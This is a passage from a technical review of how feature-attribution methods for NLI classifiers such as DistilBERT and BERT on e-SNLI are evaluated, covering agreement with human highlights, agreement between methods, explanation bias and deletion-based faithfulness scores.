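Averaging the profiles would give a more central explanation than picking one run. If the runs vary independently and roughly normally around a common average, the mean profile of nine runs should be about 25% closer to the tenth than another single run would be. Loncour and colleagues compare each run's explanation with an average of this kind. However, a mean profile does not describe any actual model, so it cannot be faithful to one.

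### The case for using a typical run

Choosing run 8 has advantages. All six methods explained the same model, so the differences between their scores cannot come from the seed. APD uses neither labels nor highlights, so Kamp and colleagues could not have picked run 8 for how well its explanations agreed with people. The procedure also guards against accidentally studying an extreme run, although none of the ten was extreme by this measure.

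These advantages support conclusions about how the methods differ on run 8, but they don't show that the same method would come out ahead on run 6. Two methods might be close enough on run 8 for another seed to reverse their order, and a single run gives no estimate of how much the results vary with the seed. APD also pools the six methods, so it doesn't show whether one method's scores stay nearly the same across runs while another's change a lot.

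Kamp and colleagues already had most of what they needed to estimate how much the results vary between runs, because calculating APD required all six methods' profiles for all ten runs. They could have repeated the whole comparison ten times without computing new attributions if those profiles covered the test set. They do not say which split they used for APD, but even profiles from the development set would have given a useful estimate.

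The same issue affects a 2024 study of phrases and word classes by Kamp and colleagues. They again trained with ten seeds, chose the least variable run and reported an F1 of 0.89. This may well be the same run, in which case the two papers are not independent evidence about how the methods behave on DistilBERT. It is also unclear which pairs the later paper analysed, because it gives the size of the test split as 9,842, which is the size of the development split.

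### Models and seeds in later studies

For their 2025 study of human highlights, Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned four models with three seeds each and averaged the results over the runs instead of picking a typical run. Unlike averaging the profiles, this keeps every explanation tied to the model that produced it. The models were BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M, with between 110 and 160 million parameters. BERT and ModernBERT use the words on both sides of each token, while Pythia and GPT-Neo use only the words before it.

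They trained for up to 10 epochs with a batch size of 16 and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for most runs, six times the rate in the DistilBERT study. Five epochs on e-SNLI took 7 to 8 hours per run, so the twelve runs would need about 90 hours of computing, which probably explains the smaller number of seeds.

The four models' F1 scores were 0.894 for BERT, 0.860 for Pythia, 0.807 for ModernBERT and 0.706 for GPT-Neo. Kamp and colleagues barely adjusted the settings for each model, so these scores may be a poor guide to what the models could achieve. The differences still affect any comparison of explanations, since GPT-Neo made nearly three times as many mistakes as BERT. Pythia's input also differed from the others' in having no separator between the two sentences.

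Work from 2026 has moved further from DistilBERT. Basu and Chakraborty tested attributions on e-SNLI with much larger models, including Mistral and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Studies of seeds still use small models, but mostly on other tasks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) includes an experiment with five seeds on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. Loncour and colleagues fine-tuned 200 models per dataset, using RoBERTa for English and its French counterpart CamemBERT. They studied the whole distribution of explanations, but on tasks other than natural language inference.

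The fewer seeds a study uses, the more likely it is to miss uncommon kinds of run. If one in ten fine-tuned models relied on a particular shortcut, the chance of missing it would be 73% with three seeds, 59% with five, 35% with ten and practically zero with 200. Even if one of ten runs used the shortcut, choosing the run with the lowest APD would probably exclude that run.

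## Agreement with people and between methods

All six attribution profiles are for the same model, run 8, so any difference between them comes from the methods. Kamp and colleagues compared the profiles with the human highlights and with each other. Other researchers had made similar comparisons and ranked the methods differently, partly because they used a different score.

### Average precision

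Atanasova and colleagues and Zaman and Belinkov measure agreement with people by average precision. They rank the tokens of an input from the highest attribution score to the lowest and go down the list. At each highlighted token, they calculate the precision so far, which is the share of tokens up to that point that are highlighted. Average precision is the mean of these values. If the highlight has $h$ tokens and the $i$-th of them to appear has rank $r_i$, then

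$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\frac{i}{r_i}.$$

The highlight for the stick pair has four words: "holds", "a", "stick" and "empty-handed". Suppose a method ranks "empty-handed" first, "stick" second, "adult" third, "holds" fourth and "a" tenth. The highlighted words then have ranks 1, 2, 4 and 10, so

$$\mathrm{AP} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{4}{10}\right) = 0.79.$$

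Most of the loss comes from "a", which the annotator marked as part of a phrase. If "a" had ranked fifth, the score would have been 0.89. Mean average precision (MAP) is the average of this score over all pairs in a dataset.

A random ranking of tokens scores a MAP of about 0.3 on e-SNLI, although only about a fifth of the tokens are highlighted. The score is above one fifth because a highlighted token ranked first has a precision of 1, and this happens often in a short list. For an input of 27 tokens with five highlighted, a random ranking averages 0.28, close to the 0.297 that Atanasova and colleagues measured for random scores. A MAP of 0.4 on this dataset is therefore a poor result.

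### Agreement@k

Average precision uses the whole ranking, but a user usually sees only the top few words. Kamp and colleagues therefore defined agreement@k, which uses only each method's k highest-ranked tokens (its top-k). A token's relevance is the share of methods that have it in their top-k, and agreement@k is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one method selected. Tokens that no method selected don't count, because agreement that most of the sentence is unimportant would otherwise raise the score.

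Suppose that one method's top-4 for the stick pair is "holds", "stick", "adult" and "empty-handed", and another's is "stick", "empty-handed", "walking" and "black". Together they select six words. The two shared words have a relevance of 1 and the other four have 0.5, so the score is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 4 \times 0.5}{6} = \frac{4}{6} = 0.67.$$

This sounds like agreement on two thirds of the words, but the methods share only two of the six. If two methods select $u$ different words between them and share $s$, the relevance values add up to $s + (u - s)/2$. Dividing by $u$ gives

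$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{s}{u}\right) = \frac{1 + J}{2},$$

where $J = s/u$ is the Jaccard index, another name for intersection over union. In the example, $J$ is one third. Two methods with no words in common score 0.5, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.5 to 1. The formula also works in reverse and for averages, since $J$ is twice the score minus 1. The lowest possible score depends on the number of methods. Six methods with no words in common would score 1/6, so a score for a pair of methods is not comparable with one for a larger group.

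The score tends to rise with $k$ and reaches 1 when $k$ equals the number of tokens. A fixed $k$ therefore makes agreement look higher on short inputs than on long ones.

To compare a method with people, Kamp and colleagues take the human top-$k$ from the annotators' combined grades. This is awkward when the annotators marked fewer than $k$ words between them. If all three marked only "sits" and "laying", a human top-4 would have to include two words that nobody marked.

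### Which methods agree with people

Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient methods with the L2 norm agree best with people. Kamp and colleagues found the highest agreement for LIME, Partition SHAP and Vanilla Gradient. (Their paper is unclear about the order of these three. It says in one place that both perturbation methods beat the gradient methods, and in another that Vanilla Gradient beat the perturbation methods.)

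The table gives the MAP scores from the two studies that used BERT on e-SNLI. Occlusion hides one token at a time and records the change in the output.

| Method | Atanasova and colleagues | Zaman and Belinkov |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.651 |
| Vanilla Gradient, mean | 0.614 | 0.653 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.547 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.511 | 0.522 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.407 |
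| Gradient × Input, mean | 0.356 | 0.395 |

Gradient × Input ranks at or near the top with the L2 norm and at the bottom with the mean. Kamp and colleagues used ferret, which ranks tokens in the same order as the mean, so their results should be compared with the "mean" rows. There, Vanilla Gradient comes first, the perturbation methods, which hide words, come next, and Gradient × Input comes last. This order is close to what Kamp and colleagues found. Most of the apparent conflict between gradient and perturbation methods therefore comes from how the gradient values are combined into one score per token.

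LIME's results are harder to reconcile, because it does poorly in the table and well in Kamp and colleagues' study. Atanasova and colleagues seem to have used few samples, which may explain part of the difference. The choice between a full ranking and a top-$k$ probably matters too. Kamp and colleagues found that the perturbation methods agreed most with people at small $k$, while the gradient methods needed a larger $k$ to do as well.

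The choice of metric can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose that a highlight has four words, and that one method ranks them 1, 2, 9 and 10 while another ranks them 1, 3, 4 and 5. The second method has the higher average precision (0.80, against 0.68 for the first), but the first method's top two words are both in the highlight, compared with only one of the second's. A researcher who shows users two words would therefore prefer the first method, while one who reports MAP would prefer the second.

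Agreement with people also depends on the model. Atanasova and colleagues tested BERT and two older kinds of network, a CNN and an LSTM. Vanilla Gradient's MAP was 0.614 for BERT, 0.600 for the CNN and 0.502 for the LSTM. The LSTM was slightly better than the CNN at the task, with an F1 of 0.793 compared with 0.768, so higher accuracy does not always bring closer agreement with people.

They also calculated MAP for networks with random weights. Vanilla Gradient scored 0.255 on the untrained BERT, which is below chance, but 0.411 on the untrained LSTM, which is higher than Gradient × Input with the mean scored on a fully trained BERT. An untrained network can't have learned which words matter, so some of the LSTM's agreement with people must have another source, possibly word position. The hypothesis normally comes last, and on neutral pairs it contains all the highlighted words, so a method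 that favoured the end of the input would agree more with people on a third of the dataset, regardless of what the words mean.

Agreement with people is also higher on words than on the connections between them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores explanations of BERT on SNLI against human annotations, both on individual tokens and on the links between spans of text. For explanations that link spans, the best average precision was 78.26% on tokens and 57.40% on links. Chance would give a lower score on links because there are many more possible links than tokens, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much harder links are. But NLI is about the relation between two sentences, and an explanation can score well on tokens while getting that relation wrong.

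### Low correlations on DistilBERT

Methods can be compared with each other without any highlights. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, did this for DistilBERT and an LSTM on five datasets, including SNLI. They trained three runs of each model and explained 500 random test inputs per dataset. They then measured how similarly two methods ranked all the tokens of an input, using Kendall's $\tau$:

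$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of tokens in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs of tokens}}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. If two rankings of four words differ only by a swap of two neighbours, five of the six pairs of words are in the same order and one is in the opposite order, so $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

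A longer paper by the same group, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, gives these averages for DistilBERT on SNLI:

| | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Grad-SHAP | Deep-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| DeepLIFT | | | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Grad-SHAP | | | | 0.09 |

DeepLIFT scores tokens by comparing the network's internal activations on the real input with those on a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

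Most of these correlations are very weak. A $\tau$ of 0.15 means that LIME and Integrated Gradients put about 58% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Only two values in the table exceed 0.15, and in both cases one method builds on the other. On this model, a shared algorithm mattered much more than a shared goal, since Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are meant to approximate the same quantity but have a correlation of 0.09.

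Neely and colleagues left the two pairs of closely related methods out of their averages. Across all five datasets, the remaining pairs had a mean correlation of 0.11 on DistilBERT and 0.43 on the LSTM. The difference is smaller on SNLI, where the correlation between LIME and Integrated Gradients reached 0.27 on the LSTM. The LSTM's high average comes mainly from the film review datasets. On one of them, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT reached 0.87.

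Kendall's $\tau$ can understate the agreement between methods because it gives unimportant tokens as much weight as important ones. Suppose two methods rank the same four tokens at the top of a 20-token input, in the same order, and rank the other 16 at random. Their expected $\tau$ is only 0.37, although their top-4 explanations are identical. Neely and colleagues show a film review in which nearly all the methods emphasise the word "technically", but the average $\tau$ for that review is 0.01. Noise among the unimportant tokens therefore explains part of the low correlations, but probably not all of it, since most of the values for SNLI are far below 0.37.

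Kamp and colleagues used agreement@k to compare their six methods and found a clearer pattern. LIME and Partition SHAP agreed far more than any other pair. The nine pairs that included Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradient agreed least, and the remaining five were in between.

### Choosing k from the profile

A fixed $k$ can cut a profile in an arbitrary place. If the fourth and fifth scores are almost equal, a top-4 includes one word and leaves out another for no good reason. If only two scores are high, a top-4 adds two words that hardly mattered. Kamp and colleagues proposed choosing $k$ separately for each profile, which they call dynamic k. They treat the scores as a sequence in sentence order and select every token that meets two conditions:

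- its score is higher than the scores of both neighbouring tokens
- its score is above the mean of the profile.

Suppose the premise of the stick pair, taken alone, has these scores:

| An | adult | dressed | in | black | holds | a | stick | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The mean is 0.10. Only "holds" and "stick" are local peaks above the mean, so $k$ is 2. "Adult" is a local peak but below the mean. The word "a" is above the mean but lower than both of its neighbours. A fixed $k$ of 3 would have added "a".

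The idea is that a high score often spreads to nearby tokens, and one token is enough to mark the place. But dynamic k can never select two neighbouring tokens, while people often mark whole phrases. For example, it could not return "holds a stick", whatever the tokens' scores. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated peaks may not match how people group words.

On e-SNLI, dynamic k selected an average of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradient, while people marked about four. Dynamic k improved agreement with other methods mainly for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient. The gains over a poorly chosen fixed k were large, reaching 0.10 for Gradient × Input at $k = 1$. The gains over a fixed k of 4 were only 0.02 for Gradient × Input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradient, and there were none over fixed values above 5.

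Chance could produce gains as small as those at $k = 4$. Two random selections of four tokens from 24 have an expected agreement of about 0.55. This rises to about 0.57 if one selection has seven tokens and the other has five, which are roughly the sizes dynamic k gives for a pair that includes one of these two methods. Dynamic k is still useful when there are no highlights for choosing a sensible $k$, but the 2023 results are weak evidence that it reveals hidden agreement between methods.

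### Word classes

Kamp and colleagues (2024) looked for a linguistic reason for the disagreement by counting the kinds of words in each method's top-4 on e-SNLI. The methods fell into two groups. Partition SHAP, LIME and Vanilla Gradient selected nouns, verbs, stop words (such as "the" and "is") and punctuation in proportions similar to each other's and to people's. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradient and Integrated Gradient × Input selected more stop words and punctuation. The methods that agreed most with each other and with people also selected similar proportions of each word class.

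Statistical tests found significant differences in 25 of 36 comparisons between the groups and none within them. These tests are hard to interpret. Taking the top four tokens from each test pair gives about 39,000 tokens per method, enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Yet the test statistics for the visibly different groups are small, and for LIME and Partition SHAP they are exactly 0.0 in all three categories. Kamp and colleagues may have run the tests on percentages instead of counts. If so, the tests are a poor guide to significance, although the differences between the groups are still real.

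Kamp and colleagues say the second group of methods prefers punctuation, which made up roughly 10% of their top-4 tokens. They suggest that this preference comes from the methods, because a full stop appears in nearly every sentence and so can't help predict the label. But two full stops make up 8% of an average input of 24.4 tokens. Similarly, about 40% of Integrated Gradient's choices were stop words, and 5 of the 14 words in the stick pair are stop words. A method that picked tokens at random would produce similar figures, so these proportions seem to reflect a lack of preference.

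Cancellation can affect the same three methods, while Vanilla Gradient avoids it and behaves like the perturbation methods. The division into two groups may therefore depend more on how the software combines the 768 numbers for each token than on language.

### From tokens to phrases

Kamp and colleagues also examined 1,963 phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", in which Vanilla Gradient, Gradient × Input, Partition SHAP and LIME had each selected at least one word. Vanilla Gradient selected the noun 99% of the time. In about half of those cases, Gradient × Input selected the determiner. Two methods can therefore select words from the same phrase without having any tokens in common.

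Kamp and colleagues kept only the phrases that all four methods had selected, so this example can't show how common such near misses are. Choosing the determiner half the time is also close to what a random choice between two words would produce.

To measure the effect over whole inputs, they compared the methods on phrases as well as on tokens. With dynamic k, the average agreement between two methods was 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases. Random selections scored 0.54 and 0.57 respectively, so the margin over chance was 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for phrases. They concluded that the methods agree more on phrases.

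But the random selections were the size of a fixed top-4, while dynamic k selects more. For Integrated Gradient, it selected 6.9 of 15.3 phrases on average, and two methods that each select nearly half the phrases will often overlap by chance. In the same paper, Kamp and colleagues computed a better baseline by shuffling the scores within each profile, applying dynamic k to the result, and measuring its agreement with the original. The table shows this baseline averaged over the six methods.

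| | Tokens | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between methods, dynamic k | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Random selections, fixed k = 4 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Shuffled profiles, dynamic k | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The margin over the shuffled baseline is about 0.03 for both tokens and phrases. Most of the extra agreement on phrases seems to come from selecting a larger share of the input.

The shuffled baseline also exposed a problem with dynamic k. Integrated Gradient's agreement with the other methods ranged from 0.58 to 0.59 on tokens, below the 0.60 it reached with its own shuffled scores. Gradient × Input's agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.60, with a baseline of 0.59. Both methods produce many negative scores, which lower the mean, so weak peaks can exceed it.

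Kamp and colleagues therefore changed the threshold to the mean of the positive scores only. This reduced the average $k$ to between 3.3 and 4.6 for every method, close to the human average of four. Vanilla Gradient's $k$ stayed at 4.6, as expected for a method without negative scores. They report that all six methods then passed the baseline test, though for four of them the lowest agreement on tokens only equals the baseline. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient each reached an agreement of at most 0.58 with any other method, compared with 0.55 by chance.

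With the new threshold, comparing phrases instead of tokens slightly raises agreement for the two methods where one would expect it, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient. Their margin over chance with the most similar method rises from 0.03 to 0.05, while the margin for the other four methods falls. Some of the disagreement comes from methods selecting different words in the same phrase, but most of it remains when phrases are compared.

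### The argument from the majority

Kamp and colleagues suggest that agreement between explanation methods can serve as indirect evidence of faithfulness. They compare this to reproducibility in science, where a finding is more credible if different procedures confirm it. When one method disagrees with the rest, that method, the majority, or all of them may be unfaithful, but they consider the majority more likely to be faithful. They speculate that Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient were among the less faithful methods in their study. They also caution against firm conclusions, because some methods may agree because of their design.

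Neely and colleagues reject this way of evaluating methods. They trace it to a 2019 paper in which Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights, the weights a network uses to combine information from different tokens, are poor explanations partly because they correlate weakly with other methods. On DistilBERT, almost none of the methods correlate, so the same reasoning would imply that at most one of them is close to the truth. Neely and colleagues think the reasoning is more likely to be wrong, because one prediction may have several faithful rankings. In the stick pair, the contradiction needs both "stick" and "empty-handed", so it is unclear which should come first, and two methods can order them differently without either being mistaken.

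The argument for trusting the majority is sound when the methods' errors are independent. Suppose three methods are each 70% accurate at identifying which sentence in a pair a model relied on more. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 78% of pairs. But if two of the methods always give the same answer, they always form the majority, which is then right on only 70%. Each method also has to be right more than half the time. If each is right on 40% of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority is right on only 35%.

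### Shared design

The independence condition fails for some of these methods. In Neely and colleagues' results for DistilBERT, the only methods that agreed even moderately were a method and its derivative. If a study included DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP and LIME, the first two would form a majority against LIME. If it instead included DeepLIFT, LIME and two variants of LIME, DeepLIFT would be in the minority. The model would be the same in both studies, so the majority would depend on which methods the researcher chose.

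In the study of run 8, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed more closely than any other pair. With the original threshold, their agreement was 0.78, which means both selected 56% of the words that either selected. Both methods hide tokens and explain the probability instead of the logit. LIME and Shapley values are also mathematically related, because some forms of weighted linear regression, the technique LIME uses, give exactly the Shapley values (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

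Without that pair, little of the majority remains. Vanilla Gradient's highest agreement with any other method was 0.68, equivalent to sharing 36% of the selected words. This is still well above its chance level of 0.56, and because Vanilla Gradient works quite differently from the perturbation methods, the agreement is probably the study's best evidence that several methods detected something real about the model.

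Zaman and Belinkov's independent test, which compared translated sentence pairs, gives mixed support for the majority. Vanilla Gradient had an average correlation of 0.57, far above the 0.06 for Gradient × Input with the mean, which is consistent with the majority. But LIME, which belongs to the majority, had only 0.04. This shows that a method can agree with people and with Partition SHAP and still do poorly on another test. It doesn't show that LIME was unfaithful to run 8, because Zaman and Belinkov's models, languages and number of LIME samples differed from Kamp and colleagues'.

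Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution method is defined by choices such as what it means to remove a word, which reference input to use, and which altered inputs count as similar to the original. On this view, methods based on different choices measure different quantities, so two methods can disagree and both be accurate. Taking a vote between them makes no sense unless they measure the same thing. Comparing methods that differ in only one choice would be more informative, since any disagreement would have a known cause.

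In the framework of Shanklin and colleagues, a faithfulness measure has to compare an explanation's claims with the model's response to an input. Agreement between methods compares explanations only with each other, which is a reason to keep it separate from faithfulness. Most of the methods would agree with each other on run B, which compares the sentences, and on run C, which only adds up separate clues, so a reader could not tell from their agreement which kind of model produced the answer.

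### Shared bias

Methods could also agree because they have the same bias. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas. They fine-tuned BERT and its successor ModernBERT with ten seeds each, and recorded which token each of the same six methods ranked first. Since no position predicts the label, they expected an unbiased method to rank each of the 20 positions first about equally often.

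They calculated two distances for each method, both from 0 to 1. One measures how far the method's choices are from an even spread, and the other measures how far they are, on average, from the choices of the other five methods. If the argument from the majority is right, the method furthest from the others should also be the most biased. This was true for position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and for bias towards particular tokens in four of the six.

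This supports part of the argument, since the results could have turned out otherwise. If most of the methods had shared a strong bias, the unbiased ones would have stood out instead. The detailed results show signs of exactly that. These are the position scores for the sequences of full stops and commas:

| Method | BERT: from an even spread | BERT: from other methods | ModernBERT: from an even spread | ModernBERT: from other methods |
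|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradient | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Vanilla Gradient is the most biased method on both models and differs most from the other methods. The least biased method, Integrated Gradient on BERT and LIME on ModernBERT, differs second most. Discarding the two methods that differ most would therefore remove both the most and the least biased. The other methods appear to share some of their bias, which makes a less biased method look unusual.

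On e-SNLI, Vanilla Gradient agreed well with people and with the perturbation methods, while Integrated Gradient was an outlier. Surprisingly, their roles are nearly reversed on the random sequences. So a method's agreement with the majority on one task is a poor guide to its reliability on another.

This experiment should be read with caution because a model trained on random labels can still come to depend on certain positions by accident, and a faithful method should then show that dependence. Kamp, Bakker and Blok expect the bias to come from the methods, because they controlled the positions and tokens in the data. Those controls can't fully rule out accidental dependence in any single model, although differences between methods on the same model must come from the methods. The random labels also gave the models no real signal to learn, while a model trained on e-SNLI has strong signals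 that could outweigh a preference for certain positions.

Kamp and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a real task, detecting whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Each text had three sentences, and the data included them in all six orders. If one sentence contains the strongest signal, an unbiased method should choose that sentence wherever it appears, and so choose each position a third of the time. Both models had an F1 above 0.98. For texts that did describe a cause, the method furthest from the others was again the most biased on each model, this time Integrated Gradient on BERT and Partition SHAP on ModernBERT. On ModernBERT, Partition SHAP's distance from an even spread was 0.11 and LIME's was 0.01, even though these two had been the closest pair on e-SNLI.

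BERT's explanations in these experiments favoured the later part of the input, especially for texts that did not describe a cause. DistilBERT derives from BERT, and in e-SNLI the later part of the input is the hypothesis, which is the only sentence annotators highlighted in neutral pairs. A bias towards late positions could therefore increase a method's agreement with people and with other methods that have the same bias. Fine-tuning DistilBERT with the hypothesis before the premise could test this. If a method's agreement with the highlights fell, position had probably contributed to the original score.

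## Testing highlights by deleting words

Agreement scores compare two sets of words and don't measure how the model behaves. In a deletion test, a researcher removes the words that an explanation marks, runs the model again and records how much its confidence falls. If the words mattered, removing them should lower confidence more than removing random words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) traces this idea to work from 2017.

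DeYoung and colleagues turned the idea into two standard scores for their benchmark, ERASER. They say that how to measure faithfulness is still an open question. They call their published table of results a "results board" instead of a leaderboard because it favours no single metric.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the words an explanation marks. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when those words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain:

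$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

The human highlight on the stick pair can serve as an example. The probabilities of contradiction here are invented.

| Input | Premise | Hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pair | An adult dressed in black holds a stick | An adult is walking away, empty-handed | 0.95 |
| Highlight removed | An adult dressed in black | An adult is walking away | 0.10 |
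| Highlight only | holds a stick | empty-handed | 0.80 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. Both are good results, because a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. It is easy to assume that higher sufficiency is better. Carton and colleagues reverse the scale by subtracting sufficiency from 1, which would give this highlight a sufficiency score of 0.85.

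Neither score penalises an explanation for marking too much. An explanation that marks the whole input has a perfect sufficiency of 0, and its comprehensiveness is usually close to the maximum. For run A, the imagined model that uses only "empty-handed", the human highlight would do well on both scores because it contains that word, even though it also marks "holds a stick", which run A never used. Methods therefore need to be compared at the same number of marked words, which DeYoung and colleagues set to the average length of the human highlights in each dataset.

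Other removal tests check whether the label changes, not how far its probability falls. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) describes one that checks whether deleting the top token changes the label, and another that finds the smallest share of top-ranked tokens that must be deleted to change it. The first test is strict. If "stick" is the top token and the model still predicts "contradiction" without it because "holds" remains, the explanation fails, even though "stick" may have mattered.

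### Scores for a whole ranking

A single cut-off wastes most of an attribution profile, so DeYoung and colleagues also average over several. They delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn. If $r_k$ is the set of tokens deleted at step $k$ and there are $B$ steps, the combined comprehensiveness is

$$\frac{1}{B+1}\sum_{k=0}^{B}\big[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\big].$$

Sufficiency has the same form but keeps only the top tokens. These scores are called the area over the perturbation curve. The steps suit long documents better than e-SNLI, because on a 21-token pair they remove about 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10 tokens, so most of them test at most the top two words.

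Atanasova and colleagues mask 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and plot the model's F1 against the share masked. With $P_i$ as the F1 after masking $i$% of the tokens, the area under this masking curve is approximately

$$\sum_{i=0,10,\dots,90} 10 \times \frac{P_i + P_{i+10}}{2}.$$

A smaller area is better, because performance should collapse early if the ranking is right. (Their printed formula subtracts each value from the starting performance, which would make a larger area better, but their results treat lower scores as better.)

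The same calculation works for a single pair, with probability in place of F1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that masking the stick pair's tokens in the order given by a good ranking lowers the probability of contradiction from 0.95 to 0.30 at 10% masked and to 0.10 from 20% onwards. The area is about 16. If a poor ranking leaves the probability at 0.95 until half the tokens are masked, and at 0.10 from 60%, the area is about 57.

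### Results for attribution methods

DeYoung and colleagues tested three ways of scoring tokens on e-SNLI, using a classifier that adds an LSTM to BERT.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random scores | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best on both measures. Attention weights were barely better than random on comprehensiveness and worse than random on sufficiency.

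The classifier's F1 was 0.960, well above the 0.89 or so that BERT reached in other studies. ERASER's document counts suggest that its neutral pairs lack their premises, and a model could easily learn that a missing premise means "neutral". If so, these scores come from an easier task than ordinary NLI.

The random row matters because deleting more text does more damage, whatever the text is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations of the T5 model on e-SNLI had a comprehensiveness of 3.81 when they marked single tokens and 4.82 when they marked linked spans. (These scores exceed 1, so they are not differences in probability.) Random tokens scored 2.56 and random spans 4.19, so the margin over chance was twice as large for tokens. On sufficiency, the margin was larger for spans, at 1.61 compared with 0.45 for tokens.

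Atanasova and colleagues found the opposite order for LIME and gradients. These are their masking areas on e-SNLI, where random scores had an area of 56.

| Method | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
| Vanilla Gradient, mean | 38.0 | 34.3 | 38.3 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 56.2 | 51.9 |
| Guided Backpropagation, mean | 53.4 | 47.7 | 44.5 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
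| Gradient × Input, mean | 57.0 | 47.1 | 49.5 |

The table omits Shapley Value Sampling because its published figure and standard deviation for BERT are identical to the random ones, probably because of a copying error. LIME's area on BERT had a standard deviation of 10.8 across five seeds, compared with about 2 for the leading gradient methods. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that explanations of the CNN are more faithful because it is simpler. But the CNN starts from an F1 of 0.768 and BERT from 0.892, so the CNN's curve would be lower even if the explanations were equally good.

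They conclude that faithfulness and agreement with people are separate properties, but on e-SNLI the two overlap more than that suggests. The same four methods do best on both measures for all three models: Vanilla Gradient with either the mean or the L2 norm, and the L2 versions of Gradient × Input and Guided Backpropagation. In all four, positive and negative values cannot cancel, which may be why they do well on both.

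The differences appear among the other methods and in the order of the best ones. On the CNN, Guided Backpropagation with the mean matched people's highlights less well than random scores did. LIME matched them far better but had a worse masking area than Guided Backpropagation. Gradient × Input with the L2 norm had the CNN's best masking area but did not match people's highlights most closely. A method's agreement with highlights therefore gives some indication of how it will do on this test, but not a reliable one. This is compatible with the near-zero correlations Basu and Chakraborty found, because they compared individual sentence pairs instead of averages for whole methods.

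### Deleting a word or replacing it

Part of a method's score may depend on whether it removes words in the same way as the test. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, compared leave-one-out, which deletes one token and records the change in output, with input marginalisation, which replaces the token instead. For the second method, BERT suggests words for the gap, and the score compares the original output with an average over those suggestions:

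$$a_j = \operatorname{logit} f(x) - \operatorname{logit} \sum_w p(w \mid x_{-j})\, f(x_{j \to w})$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the label, $p(w \mid x_{-j})$ is BERT's probability for word $w$ in the gap, $x_{j \to w}$ is the input with that word filled in, and $\operatorname{logit} p = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$. Kim and colleagues proposed the method in 2020 and reported that it beat leave-one-out, but their test also used BERT to replace words.

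Pham and colleagues ran both kinds of test on e-SNLI. They removed up to 20% of the tokens and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, with lower scores being better.

| How the method removes a word | Test deletes words | Test replaces words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | **0.251** | 0.333 |
| Substitutes padding | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Substitutes an unknown-word token | 0.374 | 0.364 |
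| Averages over BERT's suggestions | 0.391 | **0.282** |

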